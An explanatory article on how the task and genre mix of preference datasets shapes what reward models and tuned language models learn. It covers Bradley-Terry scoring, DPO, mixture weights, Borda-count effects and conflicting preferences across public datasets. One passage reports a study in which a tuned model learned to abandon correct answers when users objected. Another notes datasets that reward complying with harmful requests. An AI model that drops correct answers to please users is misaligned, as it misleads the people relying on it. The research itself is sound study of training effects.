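# Balancing human preference datasets: how the mix of tasks and genres shapes what a language model learns to value

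## What is a preference dataset, and what would make one balanced?

A preference dataset is a collection of judgments about which of two answers to the same request is better. Developers of large language models use these datasets late in training, once a model can already write fluent text and follow most instructions. Training on the comparisons shifts the model towards the sort of answer that people choose, or that another model chooses on their behalf. What the model learns depends on what the dataset contains. If nearly all the comparisons are between computer programs, they provide very little evidence about what makes a poem good. This is why researchers and developers are interested in "balancing" preference data, though they use the word for several different things.

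The word "values" is also ambiguous. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, point out that in reinforcement learning a "value" is a number that the algorithm computes and updates, whereas a human value usually means a moral or ethical principle. For questions about datasets, it is enough to use "values" in a narrow, operational sense, to mean what a reward model scores higher or what a tuned model consistently does or says when it has a choice.

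### From one comparison to a tuned model

Suppose someone asks an assistant how to get red wine out of a wool rug. One response gives four steps and a warning about hot water. The other recommends a professional cleaner in two sentences. An annotator picks the one with the steps. The prompt, the two responses and the label recording the choice make up one preference pair.

Anthropic collected its early data in roughly this way. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers chatted with a model, saw two candidate responses at each turn and chose the one to continue with. A typical conversation yielded about four comparisons. The crowdworkers could also say how strongly they preferred a response, but the team dropped the weakest preferences and counted all the others equally, so a clear preference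 and an overwhelming one got the same label.

Lambert notes in *Preference Data*, a textbook chapter on how developers collect comparisons, that both responses in a pair may be wrong and the preferred one only less wrong. Some pairs don't need an annotator. In mathematics, a program can check which answer is correct. For a prompt with a constraint, such as a poem in which every sentence starts with "g", a developer can generate one response with the constraint in the prompt and one without it, then label the first as preferred.

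To learn from such labels, a model needs some assumption that connects them to scores. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$ and makes the probability of preferring one response depend only on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Using a single number to represent a preference is a substantial assumption. Lambert and colleagues trace it back through Bentham's utilitarianism and mention economists who doubt that anyone can measure preferences this way.

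A reward model is a language model with an extra layer that outputs this score. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write its training loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one. The loss is small when the preferred response scores well above the rejected one and large when the order is wrong. It is an average over all pairs, so a task with ten times as many pairs contributes ten times as many terms. And because only differences count, adding five points to every response to one prompt changes nothing. The pairs can therefore show which of two answers about the rug is better, but not whether a good answer about a rug deserves a higher score than a good sonnet.

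In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer then tunes the policy, meaning the language model that writes the responses, to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The policy $\pi$ writes a response, the reward model scores it, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The second term is a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from its starting point $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally a model trained to imitate example responses, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The constant $\beta$ scales the penalty. Without the penalty, the policy could produce text unlike anything in the reward model's training data, where the scores are unreliable, or repeat one high-scoring answer.

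Rafailov and colleagues showed that the separate reward model is dispensable. The RLHF objective has an exact solution, in which the best policy takes each response's probability under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, multiplies it by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving that for the reward gives $\beta \log \big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one reward from the other, so the awkward prompt term cancels. What remains is the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO):

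$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Each update makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, with a larger weight on pairs that the policy currently orders wrongly. At the start of training the policy equals its reference, so every pair has a weight of one half. As the policy learns to order a pair correctly by a wide margin, that pair's weight falls toward zero. The rejected response matters as much as the preferred one, and the model can learn any feature that reliably separates the two.

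### Prompts, responses and labels

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, break the making of a preference dataset into three steps. With $p$ for the prompt, $r_A$ and $r_B$ for the responses and $y$ now for the label, they write

$$\Pr(p, r_A, r_B, y) = \Pr(p)\cdot \Pr(r_A, r_B \mid p)\cdot \Pr(y \mid r_A, r_B, p)$$

To build a preference dataset, someone chooses prompts, one or more language models generate two responses to each, and a person or model picks the better one. The dataset can become unbalanced at any of these steps.

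A preference dataset's balance depends partly on its prompts. Many developers draw prompts from WildChat, a large collection of real conversations between users and chatbots. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), a report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, notes that WildChat contains a great deal of role-play. A developer who samples from it without checking the mix of tasks will get many comparisons between pieces of role-play, whether or not they want them.

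Annotators can only show a preference for a feature if the two responses to a prompt differ in it. If both responses to every prompt are polite, no annotator can show a preference for politeness. Movva and colleagues call the features that do vary within pairs *measurable preferences*. Which features vary depends on who writes the responses. Responses may be on-policy, from the model that the developer is tuning, or off-policy, from other models or from people. Lambert notes that practitioners also use "on-policy" for responses from close relatives of the model.

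Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, trained a model on a dataset with lopsided responses, in which one large model had written every preferred response and one small model every rejected one. The large model was 22.5 times as likely as the small one to abandon a correct answer when a user objected. None of the pairs openly showed this behavior, but the tuned model abandoned correct answers 35% of the time, compared with 0.6% when the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected labels.

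The labels contain what Movva and colleagues call *expressed preferences*, the features that predict which response annotators chose. These can reflect very few people. Bai and colleagues found that roughly 20 crowdworkers accounted for about 80% of their data. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers' choices only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

### The datasets that researchers compare

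The same few public datasets recur in research on this subject. Movva and colleagues analysed seven of the datasets below side by side, and Lambert discusses the other two, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback.

| Dataset | Prompts | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers' requests for help, and their attempts to provoke harmful answers | Human: the same crowdworkers |
| LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) | Whatever visitors to a public model-comparison site type in | Human: the visitors' votes |
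| PRISM | Conversations about values, often on contentious topics | Human: annotators |
| Community Alignment | Conversations about values, under the same instruction as PRISM | Human: annotators |
| Reddit/SHP (Stanford Human Preferences) | Reddit posts, with comments as the responses | Human: upvotes |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Questions that bear on safety | Presented as human preference data; one version merges several attributes into a single label |
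| HelpSteer | Varied tasks and, in its third version, several languages | Human: annotators for NVIDIA |
| UltraFeedback | General instructions | Model: a language model's ratings |
| Tulu 3 mix | Instructions that cover a range of skills | Model: a GPT model as judge |

The labels in the table record different kinds of acts. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers who were trying to provoke harm picked the *more harmful* response. Reddit users upvote individual comments, and researchers then create comparisons from the vote counts. UltraFeedback also provides scores for individual responses, and its users typically pair the highest-rated response to a prompt with a randomly chosen lower-rated one.

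### Where comparisons sit in training today

*Constitutional AI* (2022), an Anthropic paper, kept human comparisons for helpfulness but replaced human labels for harmlessness with a model's feedback. Lambert writes that the split between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, and that as of 2026 no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it.

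*Olmo 3* is a useful example because its developers released everything. They trained the base model with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. For the version that reasons step by step, the DPO stage used response pairs on 200,000 prompts, and no annotator judged any of the pairs. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model wrote the preferred responses and a 0.6-billion-parameter one wrote the rejected ones, on the assumption that the larger model is generally better. Ettinger and colleagues had found that training their model to imitate more of the large model's responses made it worse, but training it to prefer those responses over poorer ones still improved it. They treat preference tuning as a way to raise capability, whereas the older view treats it as a way to match human values.

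Olmo 3 Instruct, the version without visible reasoning, uses more varied preference data. According to Blank and colleagues, the data combines 125,000 pairs from the same two Qwen models, another 125,000 drawn from a pool of 23 models and judged by GPT-4.1, and 10,000 from longer conversations.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, which uses automatic checks where they exist. A program compares a mathematical answer with the reference, runs test cases on code, or checks whether a response obeyed each constraint in the prompt. Developers call these verifiable rewards. For general chat, a language model scores each response between 0 and 1, sometimes by comparing it with a reference answer. Chat made up about a fifth of the roughly 105,000 prompts in this stage for the reasoning model. Verifiable rewards have therefore replaced preferences in much of the training for mathematics and code,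 but for advice, fiction and anything else without a checkable answer, the training signal still comes from people's preferences or a model's imitation of them.

### Four meanings of "balanced"

A developer who wants a balanced dataset might match the proportions of its task categories (coding, advice, summarization and so on) to real use, give each category an equal number of pairs, or weight categories by importance or difficulty, with extra pairs where mistakes are serious or the model is weak. Balance can also apply to the responses. For example, the preferred response should be longer than the rejected one about as often as it is shorter, so that length doesn't become a shortcut, meaning a surface feature that predicts the label but isn't what the annotators set out to judge.

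These goals conflict even in a very small dataset. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, had contractors sort the prompts that OpenAI's customers submitted by type of use. Here are 1,000 pairs divided according to those shares, and then equally:

| Category | Proportional to use | Equal | Change in weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | 456 | 100 | ×0.2 |
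| Open question answering | 124 | 100 | ×0.8 |
| Brainstorming | 112 | 100 | ×0.9 |
| Chat | 84 | 100 | ×1.2 |
| Rewriting | 66 | 100 | ×1.5 |
| Summarization | 42 | 100 | ×2.4 |
| Classification | 35 | 100 | ×2.9 |
| Other | 35 | 100 | ×2.9 |
| Closed question answering | 26 | 100 | ×3.8 |
| Extraction | 19 | 100 | ×5.3 |

The proportional version serves the typical request, but its 19 extraction pairs may be too few for someone who wants names and dates pulled out of a contract. Equal shares give extraction more weight but remove more than three quarters of the evidence on what most people ask for. They are also hard to achieve, because the developer must collect more extraction pairs, repeat the existing ones about five times each, or cut every category down to 19 and keep only 190 pairs in total.

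Equal shares also depend on how the categories are defined. "Generation" includes short stories, advertising copy and other genres, each with its own standards of quality. Splitting it into four genres gives 13 categories with about 77 pairs each, which raises generation's total share of the data from 10% to 31%, though nobody's needs have changed. Proportional shares don't have this problem, since the parts of a category add up to the same total however it is divided.

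Balancing length also changes the mix of tasks. Suppose the longer response wins 70% of the generation pairs and half of the others. A developer who deletes pairs until length no longer predicts the winner has to remove about 182 of the 456 generation pairs, which reduces generation from 46% of the dataset to 34%. The deleted pairs may include some in which the longer story won because it was better.

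Weighting by importance deliberately departs from real use. The first batch of HH-RLHF held 44,000 comparisons about helpfulness and 42,000 from attempts to provoke harm, which probably make up much less than half of ordinary requests. Safety sources supply around 6% of the 200,000 DPO prompts for *Olmo 3*. Ettinger and colleagues arrived at that figure by trying several mixes and keeping the one that performed best in their experiments, rather than by deriving it from a principle. This is also importance weighting, but it uses a set of benchmarks in place of a judgment about what matters.

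## How do the proportions of a dataset enter the reward that a model learns?

Mixture weights, the shares of the training pairs or of the training loss that come from each task, act on a reward model through its loss function. Write $D_k$ for the pairs from task $k$ and $w_k$ for that task's mixture weight. The loss on the whole dataset is then

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = \sum_k w_k\,\mathcal{L}_k(r), \qquad \mathcal{L}_k(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D_k}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

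If a developer pools the pairs, each task's weight equals its share of the pairs. In a dataset with 456 generation pairs and 19 extraction pairs, generation gets 24 times the weight of extraction. *AutoMixAlign* (Corrado, Katz-Samuels and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual alternative, which divides each task's total loss by its number of pairs. All tasks then have equal weight, and one extraction pair counts as much as 24 generation pairs. The paper criticises both methods because pooling favours the largest dataset, and equal weights can make a model concentrate on easy tasks at the expense of hard ones.

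A developer can raise a task's weight by drawing its pairs more often or by multiplying their loss. The two have the same effect on a training step on average, but drawing pairs more often also changes which examples the model sees. *Beyond Data Schedule* (2026) separates these effects in pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from ordinary text. Raising the multiplier on the mathematics loss while keeping the mix of text fixed improved results on both a mathematics and a general-knowledge benchmark.

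### When the weights cancel out

If a reward model had separate parameters for each task, any positive weights on the tasks would lead to the same reward model. The coding parameters would affect only the coding loss, and the same values minimise that loss whether its weight is 0.01 or 0.9. The labels don't force a trade-off between tasks either, because the prompts differ. A reward model can score short answers higher on coding questions and long answers higher on history questions.

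Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove a more general version of this. They show that the Bradley-Terry loss equals a constant plus

$$\sum_{x,\,\{y,y'\}} f(x,\{y,y'\})\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(p(y \succ y' \mid x)\,\Big\|\,\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)\Big)$$

Here $f$ is how often the dataset includes a comparison of these two responses, and $p$ is how often annotators prefer $y$ to $y'$ in those comparisons. The divergence is zero when the model's predicted rate equals the real one and positive otherwise. If the model can match every rate, all the terms reach zero and the frequencies don't matter. If it can't, some error remains, and the same error adds less to the loss on rarer comparisons.

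Real reward models don't fit their data perfectly, partly because tasks share features. The parameters that detect a joke or a bulleted list in one task also detect it in another. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) warns that if many preferred responses are detailed or polite, training may raise the weight on detail or politeness even on prompts where neither is relevant. A small model may also lack the capacity to learn all the exceptions, such as that bullet points are helpful in a recipe but odd in a condolence letter.

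Scarce data also make the measured preference rate less precise. If annotators prefer one kind of response 80% of the time, the rate in a sample of 19 pairs will fall between 71% and 89% about two times in three. With 456 pairs, that range narrows to 78–82%. Pukdee and colleagues find that learning needs fewer pairs when the margins are large and when the comparisons connect the responses to one another.

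Sharing parameters helps if people who want data extracted from a contract like the same things as everyone else, because the generation pairs then provide information that 19 extraction pairs can't. But if those people like the opposite, the generation pairs train the model to reward responses they dislike.

### A joke in two tasks

Suppose every pair in a dataset contains one response with a joke and one without, and the two are otherwise equally good. People prefer the response with the joke in 80% of comparisons in task A, casual chat, and in 30% of comparisons in task B, drafting work emails.

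A reward model with a separate coefficient for each task gives jokes a score of $\log(0.8/0.2) = +1.39$ in chat and $\log(0.3/0.7) = -0.85$ in emails. Changing the mix of the two tasks does not change these scores.

Now suppose the model has only one coefficient, $\theta$, for jokes in general. If task A has share $w$ of the pairs, the joke wins a fraction $p = 0.8w + 0.3(1-w) = 0.3 + 0.5w$ of all comparisons. The loss is $-p\log\sigma(\theta) - (1-p)\log(1-\sigma(\theta))$, and its slope is $\sigma(\theta) - p$. The slope is zero when the predicted rate equals the overall rate, so

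$$\theta = \log\frac{p}{1-p} = \operatorname{logit}(0.3 + 0.5w)$$

The score changes sign at $w = 0.4$. Below that share, the reward model penalises jokes in chat, even though four out of five people there prefer them. Above it, the model rewards jokes in work emails. (Public preference datasets do reward some features in opposite directions.)

Tuning the policy then exaggerates the result. If the two responses start equally likely, the exact solution to the RLHF objective gives the joke odds of $e^{\theta/\beta}$ after tuning, which equals $(p/(1-p))^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, this raises the annotators' odds to the tenth power. A 55% preference has odds of 1.22, and $1.22^{10}$ is about 7.4, so the tuned policy produces the joke 88% of the time.

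| Share of task A in the pairs | Comparisons won by the joke | Score for a joke | Responses with a joke after tuning, $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | −0.41 | 2% |
| 35% | 47.5% | −0.10 | 27% |
| 40% | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 45% | 52.5% | +0.10 | 73% |
| 50% | 55% | +0.20 | 88% |
| 90% | 75% | +1.10 | over 99.9% |

Near the tipping point, a small change in the mix has a large effect. Increasing task A's share of the pairs from 35% to 45% raises the share of joking responses from 27% to 73% in both tasks.

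Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that a policy that maximises reward, with no penalty for departing from the reference model, turns a 51% preference into a 100% one. When the usual penalty is added, with weight $\beta$, the policy's proportions match the reward model's only if $\beta$ is 1 and the reference model gives every response the same probability.

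In practice, reference models favor some responses over others from the start. When Xiao and colleagues sampled two responses to each prompt, the reference version of Llama-2-7B usually gave one of them nearly all of their combined probability. They suspect that length explains much of this, since the probability of a response shrinks with every added word. In the joke example, the reward from an even mix raises the share of jokes to 88% if the reference model jokes half the time, but only to 45% if it jokes 10% of the time.

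The proposed remedy replaces the penalty with a bonus for varied output, which makes the policy reproduce the reward model's proportions. On Llama-2-7B with $\beta = 1$, it reduced a measure of the mismatch from 2.23 to 1.57. With $\beta = 0.1$, one version reduced the measure from 1.53 to 1.33, but the average response grew from 131 to 256 tokens (words or pieces of words).

Matching the proportions wouldn't solve the problem in the joke example, though. At an even mix, a policy that always jokes gives 55% of users what they prefer. A policy that jokes 55% of the time does slightly worse, at 50.5%, because it jokes without regard to what each user wants. A policy that jokes in chat and never in emails satisfies 75%. Most of the loss therefore comes from pooling the two tasks under one coefficient.

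### Why scores from different tasks aren't comparable

Bradley-Terry training depends only on the differences between scores for the same prompt, so all of a prompt's scores can shift up or down together by an arbitrary amount. If a reward model gives a Python function 6 and a sonnet 2, the four-point difference comes from the network's initial weights and how it happened to generalise. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a reward model as "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device".

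These offsets don't affect the exact RLHF solution, because rescaling the probabilities for each prompt removes them. But they matter when a developer compares raw scores across prompts. For example, a developer who keeps only responses that score above 3 might discard good sonnets and keep mediocre code.

Reward gaps between two responses to the same prompt are better defined, but they measure how much annotators agree. If annotators choose one response 95% of the time, the gap is $\log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94$. At 60% agreement, it is 0.41. The first gap is about seven times as large, whether or not the choice matters seven times as much. Annotators might agree almost unanimously that an answer should not repeat the question, but split 60–40 on which of two explanations of a drug interaction is safer.

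This gives tasks with clear answers more influence on the policy than their share of the prompts suggests. Suppose the reward model scores two tasks separately, but the policy has a single habit across both, which is whether to state its conclusion at the start or the end. For calculations, 20% of the prompts, annotators want the conclusion first 95% of the time. For advice, the other 80%, they want it last 60% of the time. The average reward for putting it first is

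$$0.2 \times 2.94 - 0.8 \times 0.41 = +0.26$$

With $\beta = 0.1$ and even starting odds, the policy puts its conclusion first about 93% of the time. Calculations would need to make up only about 12% of the prompts to reverse this preference.

Automatic labels make the scale even harder to interpret. If a program labels the correct answer to every mathematics problem as preferred, the agreement is 100% and the best-fitting gap is infinite. The gap a model actually learns then depends on when training stops and on anything else that keeps the scores small.

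In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) try to recover the missing information about preference strength from indirect signals such as response time, assuming that people decide faster when their preference is strong. Because some annotators are quicker than others, the method ranks comparisons only within groups where the signal means roughly the same thing, such as one annotator's choices. In simulations with known preferences, it matched the accuracy of standard training while using 61–83% as much data. However, the simulated response times were designed to depend on preference strength, and real annotators may also slow down because a task is difficult.

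### Hidden context and the Borda count

In the joke example, the prompt shows which task it belongs to, and the model goes wrong only because it has a single coefficient. Sometimes the prompt doesn't contain the information. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects the labels but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as who the annotator was, what instructions they had and which dataset a pair came from.

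They give the example of a college admissions assistant that learns from its users' feedback. Most of the users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, US federal aid for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose one unit of value from reading about the grants and 20% gain twenty. Including the information adds 3.2 units per user on average, but users prefer the response without it in 80% of comparisons, so the reward model learns to give lower scores to responses that include it.

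Their main theorem shows that, in general, pooled training ranks responses by *Borda count*, which here means the average probability that a response beats each of the alternatives. The name comes from a voting rule in which candidates earn points for every rival that a voter ranks below them.

Suppose a developer pools two datasets that compare responses to requests for feedback on a short story. The first has 60% of the comparisons, and its annotators rank frank criticism first, gentle criticism second and praise last. The second has 40%, and its annotators rank gentle criticism first, praise second and frank criticism last.

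| Response | Against frank criticism | Against gentle criticism | Against praise | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank criticism | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Gentle criticism | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Praise | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Frank criticism beats each of the others head to head, but gentle criticism gets the highest score because it always beats praise. The annotators in the first dataset could move frank criticism into first place by falsely claiming to prefer praise to gentle criticism, which would lower the average for gentle criticism to 40%. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that an incentive to misreport is a known weakness of Borda voting.

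In a synthetic test, the alternatives lay on a line from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, each alternative was worth its position on the line. Above 0.8, it was worth either twice its position or nothing, with equal probability, depending on a hidden variable. The average value therefore rises along the whole line, but the Borda count drops by half at 0.8, from about 90% to 45%. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count.

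They also looked for hidden context in HH-RLHF, whose annotators judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They trained reward models that output both an average and a spread of values for each response, and used them to estimate how much of the variation in value the text itself explains. The estimates were 89% for the helpfulness data, 77% for the harmlessness data and 53% for the two combined.

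The theorem assumes unlimited data, comparisons between uniformly random pairs of alternatives, and a reward model that can give each alternative any score. A typical preference dataset has two responses to a prompt and one label, so the model has to estimate most of the win rates by generalising from other prompts. Pooling can also be harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the learned ranking agrees with the ranking by average value if the hidden differences act like independent noise of the same kind on every response. But they also prove that no method can always recover that ranking from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data, so a better training algorithm can't replace the missing information about strength or context.

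*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) adds that the analogy with voting is imperfect. An election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model can write a practically endless variety of responses, and the ones it writes change during training.

### How the reward depends on who wrote the responses

The story feedback example assumes that the dataset compares the three kinds of response equally often. If the responses came from a policy that rarely writes pure praise, the same annotators would produce a different reward. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) proves that if a policy $\pi$ writes both responses in every pair, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model reproduces each response's average win rate against $\pi$'s output. A response's rank therefore depends on what else the policy tends to write.

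For the story feedback, let $c$ be the share of praise in the policy's output. Frank criticism has a higher average win rate than gentle criticism, and so a higher score, when $c$ is below 20%. Gentle criticism scores higher when $c$ is above 20%. Switching to a model that praises more often can therefore reverse the ranking, even though the annotators' preferences haven't changed.

Munos and colleagues show that when no single set of scores can match the real preferences, the learned scores always depend on the mix of comparisons in the data. In their example, three people each rank three responses consistently, but when their preferences are pooled, the first response beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first, each by two to one. No scores can reproduce this cycle, so any scores are a compromise that depends on which comparisons are most common. They conclude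 that developers who alternate between tuning a policy and collecting new comparisons need to relearn the reward model each time.

The theorem shows that some change of policy would alter the reward, but not that a typical change would alter it much. If Bradley-Terry scores fit the preferences exactly and data are unlimited, the reward doesn't depend on the policy. Munos and colleagues propose to avoid the dependence in other cases with a preference model, which takes both responses as input and predicts which one people will choose. If the model fits perfectly, its prediction doesn't depend on how often each pair appears, but they acknowledge that it may when data are limited or the model is imperfect. They tested their approach on summarization but didn't treat the results as proof that it beats a reward model, since the two methods rely on different models of preference.

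The writers of the responses matter even more when they determine the labels. Pukdee and colleagues consider data in which one source writes every preferred response and another writes every rejected one, each without reference to the other. Bradley-Terry scores fit such data perfectly, and the score is

$$r(x,y) = \log\frac{p_+(y \mid x)}{p_-(y \mid x)}$$

where $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the probabilities that the preferred and rejected sources would write $y$. For data like those behind the reasoning version of *Olmo 3*, where the two sources were a large and a small Qwen model, the ideal score is high for anything the large model is more likely to write, which includes correct reasoning but also its favourite phrases. Developers who generate several responses and label the best one as preferred build their selection procedure into the reward in a similar way.

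### Can a larger model infer the task from the prompt?

The joke example assumes a single coefficient for jokes, which no modern reward model has. A modern reward model takes the prompt as input, and a large enough network can learn that jokes suit a chat but not a work email. Similarly, Corrado and colleagues write that a language model can usually match the loss of models tuned on a single task, and do so on every task at once. If so, the mixture weights should matter less as models grow, at least for tasks with plenty of data and recognisable prompts.

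Training may still fail to find a good solution even if one exists. Corrado and colleagues assume the capacity rather than test it, and in their own experiments ordinary mixing often did badly on one or more tasks. Their method gives more weight to whichever task is furthest behind its specialist, and raised average performance by up to 9.42% over DPO with uniform mixing. If the weights had cancelled out, changing them during training should have made little difference.

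In a related reinforcement learning experiment, *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) tuned a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on a mix of 90% mathematics and 10% chat. The result was still worse than a model trained for two passes on mathematics alone. In a Llama model of similar size, the updates that would improve mathematics often conflicted with those that would improve chat. These models were policies, but shared parameters would cause the same kind of interference in reward models.

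*RM-OPD* (2026) tests reward models more directly, using generative ones, which write out a judgment instead of computing only a score. Adding code to the mathematics training did little harm, but adding safety introduced conflicting standards and limited overall performance. The model combined the skills better when it learned from detailed feedback on its own judgments instead of occasional rewards, which suggests that the training method was at least as much of a constraint as the model's capacity.

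Even a larger model can use only the information in the prompt. "What do you think of my story?" doesn't indicate whether annotators were told to favor honesty or encouragement. If two datasets contain that prompt but their annotators followed opposite instructions, a model of any size gets contradictory labels for identical text, and the score it learns depends on how many pairs came from each dataset.

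## Do different preference datasets reward the same things?

Movva and colleagues compared seven public datasets and found a few shared preferences and many conflicting ones. The datasets fairly consistently reward direct answers and structured formatting, but a refusal, a joke or a firm opinion helps a response in some and hurts it in others.

### How to find out what a dataset rewards

Movva and colleagues wanted a method that could find unexpected features. A researcher could list features, such as politeness and humour, and check whether each one predicts the labels, but this only tests features someone has already thought of.

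They converted every response into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents the text's meaning, and subtracted one response's embedding from the other's. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rebuild its input from a few active features, on these differences. Each dataset had its own autoencoder with 32 features, about four of which were active for a typical pair. A feature's value is positive if response A shows more of it, negative if response B does, and zero if it doesn't distinguish them.

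The features are just numbers at first. To name each one, the researchers showed GPT-5 five pairs with large values for that feature and asked what distinguished the two responses in each pair. GPT-5-mini then applied the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers kept it only if the results correlated significantly with the feature's values. In the average dataset, about 20 of the 32 features passed this test. Only about five passed when the researchers replaced the autoencoder with principal component analysis, a standard way of summarising data.

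The last step connects each feature $z_j$ to the labels with a logistic regression:

$$\Pr(y=1) = \sigma\big(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma\,\ell_\Delta\big)$$

Here $y=1$ means that annotators chose response A, and $\ell_\Delta$ is the difference in word count. Without the word count, the estimated effect of a feature such as "gives examples" could include the effect of making responses longer. Movva and colleagues report each result as a change in win rate, which is the predicted chance that A wins when A has more of the feature, minus the chance that A wins when B has more of it. Because they shuffled the order of the responses, a change of −31 percentage points means that the response with more of the feature wins roughly 34.5% of comparisons and the other wins 65.5%.

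They removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding problems. Correctness might decide most of the preference labels on those questions, and embeddings are unlikely to capture it. The findings therefore apply to advice, opinion, conversation and creative writing, not to the full datasets.

### How much the features explain

The researchers measured prediction with AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. The features averaged 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model fine-tuned on the same data, but the gap varied a lot between datasets. On LMArena the features scored 0.700 and the reward model 0.716, so a short list of features explains nearly everything the reward model could predict. On HH-RLHF the scores were 0.587 and 0.789, so the list is missing much of what the annotators wanted.

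Some Community Alignment annotators also explained why they preferred a response. A language model judged that 60.4% of 5,000 explanations matched at least one of the four active features for that pair of responses, compared with 33.3% for four randomly chosen inactive features. The 33.3% rate suggests that some of the descriptions are broad or the judge was lenient, so the gap between the two rates is better evidence than the 60.4% alone. Three outside machine learning researchers reviewed 47 of the most predictive features, and by their median ratings all 47 were clear and 41 were helpful for understanding what people prefer.

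### Where the datasets conflict

The sharpest conflicts concern harmful requests, although tone and certainty also divide the datasets.

| Subject | Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| | HH-RLHF | Engages with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| | PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request | −34 |
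| | Tulu 3 mix | Fulfils a request that violates content guidelines | +10 |
| Tone | Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |
| | HH-RLHF | Has a neutral tone without profanity | +14 |
| | PRISM | Has a neutral, formal tone | +9 |
| Certainty | Reddit | Gives a definitive answer | +8 |
| | PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions | −8 |
| Format | LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
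| | Community Alignment | Uses prose instead of lists | −48 |

The LMArena refusals in the first row are mostly real refusals. Movva and colleagues read the pairs with the largest values and found that one response declined a toxic request while the other often complied, and voters overwhelmingly chose the second. HH-RLHF's published labels count the less harmful response as preferred, so they train a reward model to do the opposite. The Tulu 3 mix also rewards compliance, although its labels came from a GPT model rather than from human visitors to a public website.

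These lists are not perfectly comparable, because each autoencoder learned its features from a single dataset. "Neutral tone", for example, may mean something slightly different in HH-RLHF than in PRISM. The researchers therefore chose 12 general features and took 10,000 random pairs of responses from each of five datasets. For each pair, GPT-5-mini marked which response showed each feature more.

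The conflicts remained, and preferences in Reddit and LMArena tended to be the opposite of those in HH-RLHF, PRISM and Community Alignment. Flippant jokes raised the win rate on Reddit and LMArena but lowered it on HH-RLHF. An informal tone was a strong advantage on LMArena but a disadvantage on PRISM, where it had a larger effect than any of the other 11 features. Reddit users liked responses that took a critical stance and stressed negative consequences, but Community Alignment's annotators disliked them.

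### The same instruction can produce different preferences

Annotators for both PRISM and Community Alignment were asked to start conversations guided by their values, but the features that Movva and colleagues found in the two datasets have little in common. The PRISM features mostly concern whether and how a response engages with a sensitive topic. For example, one response gives information about abortion and the other declines to discuss it. In Community Alignment, nearly every response engages, and the responses differ in whether they recommend budget or luxury, tradition or technology, and practical steps or a change of mindset.

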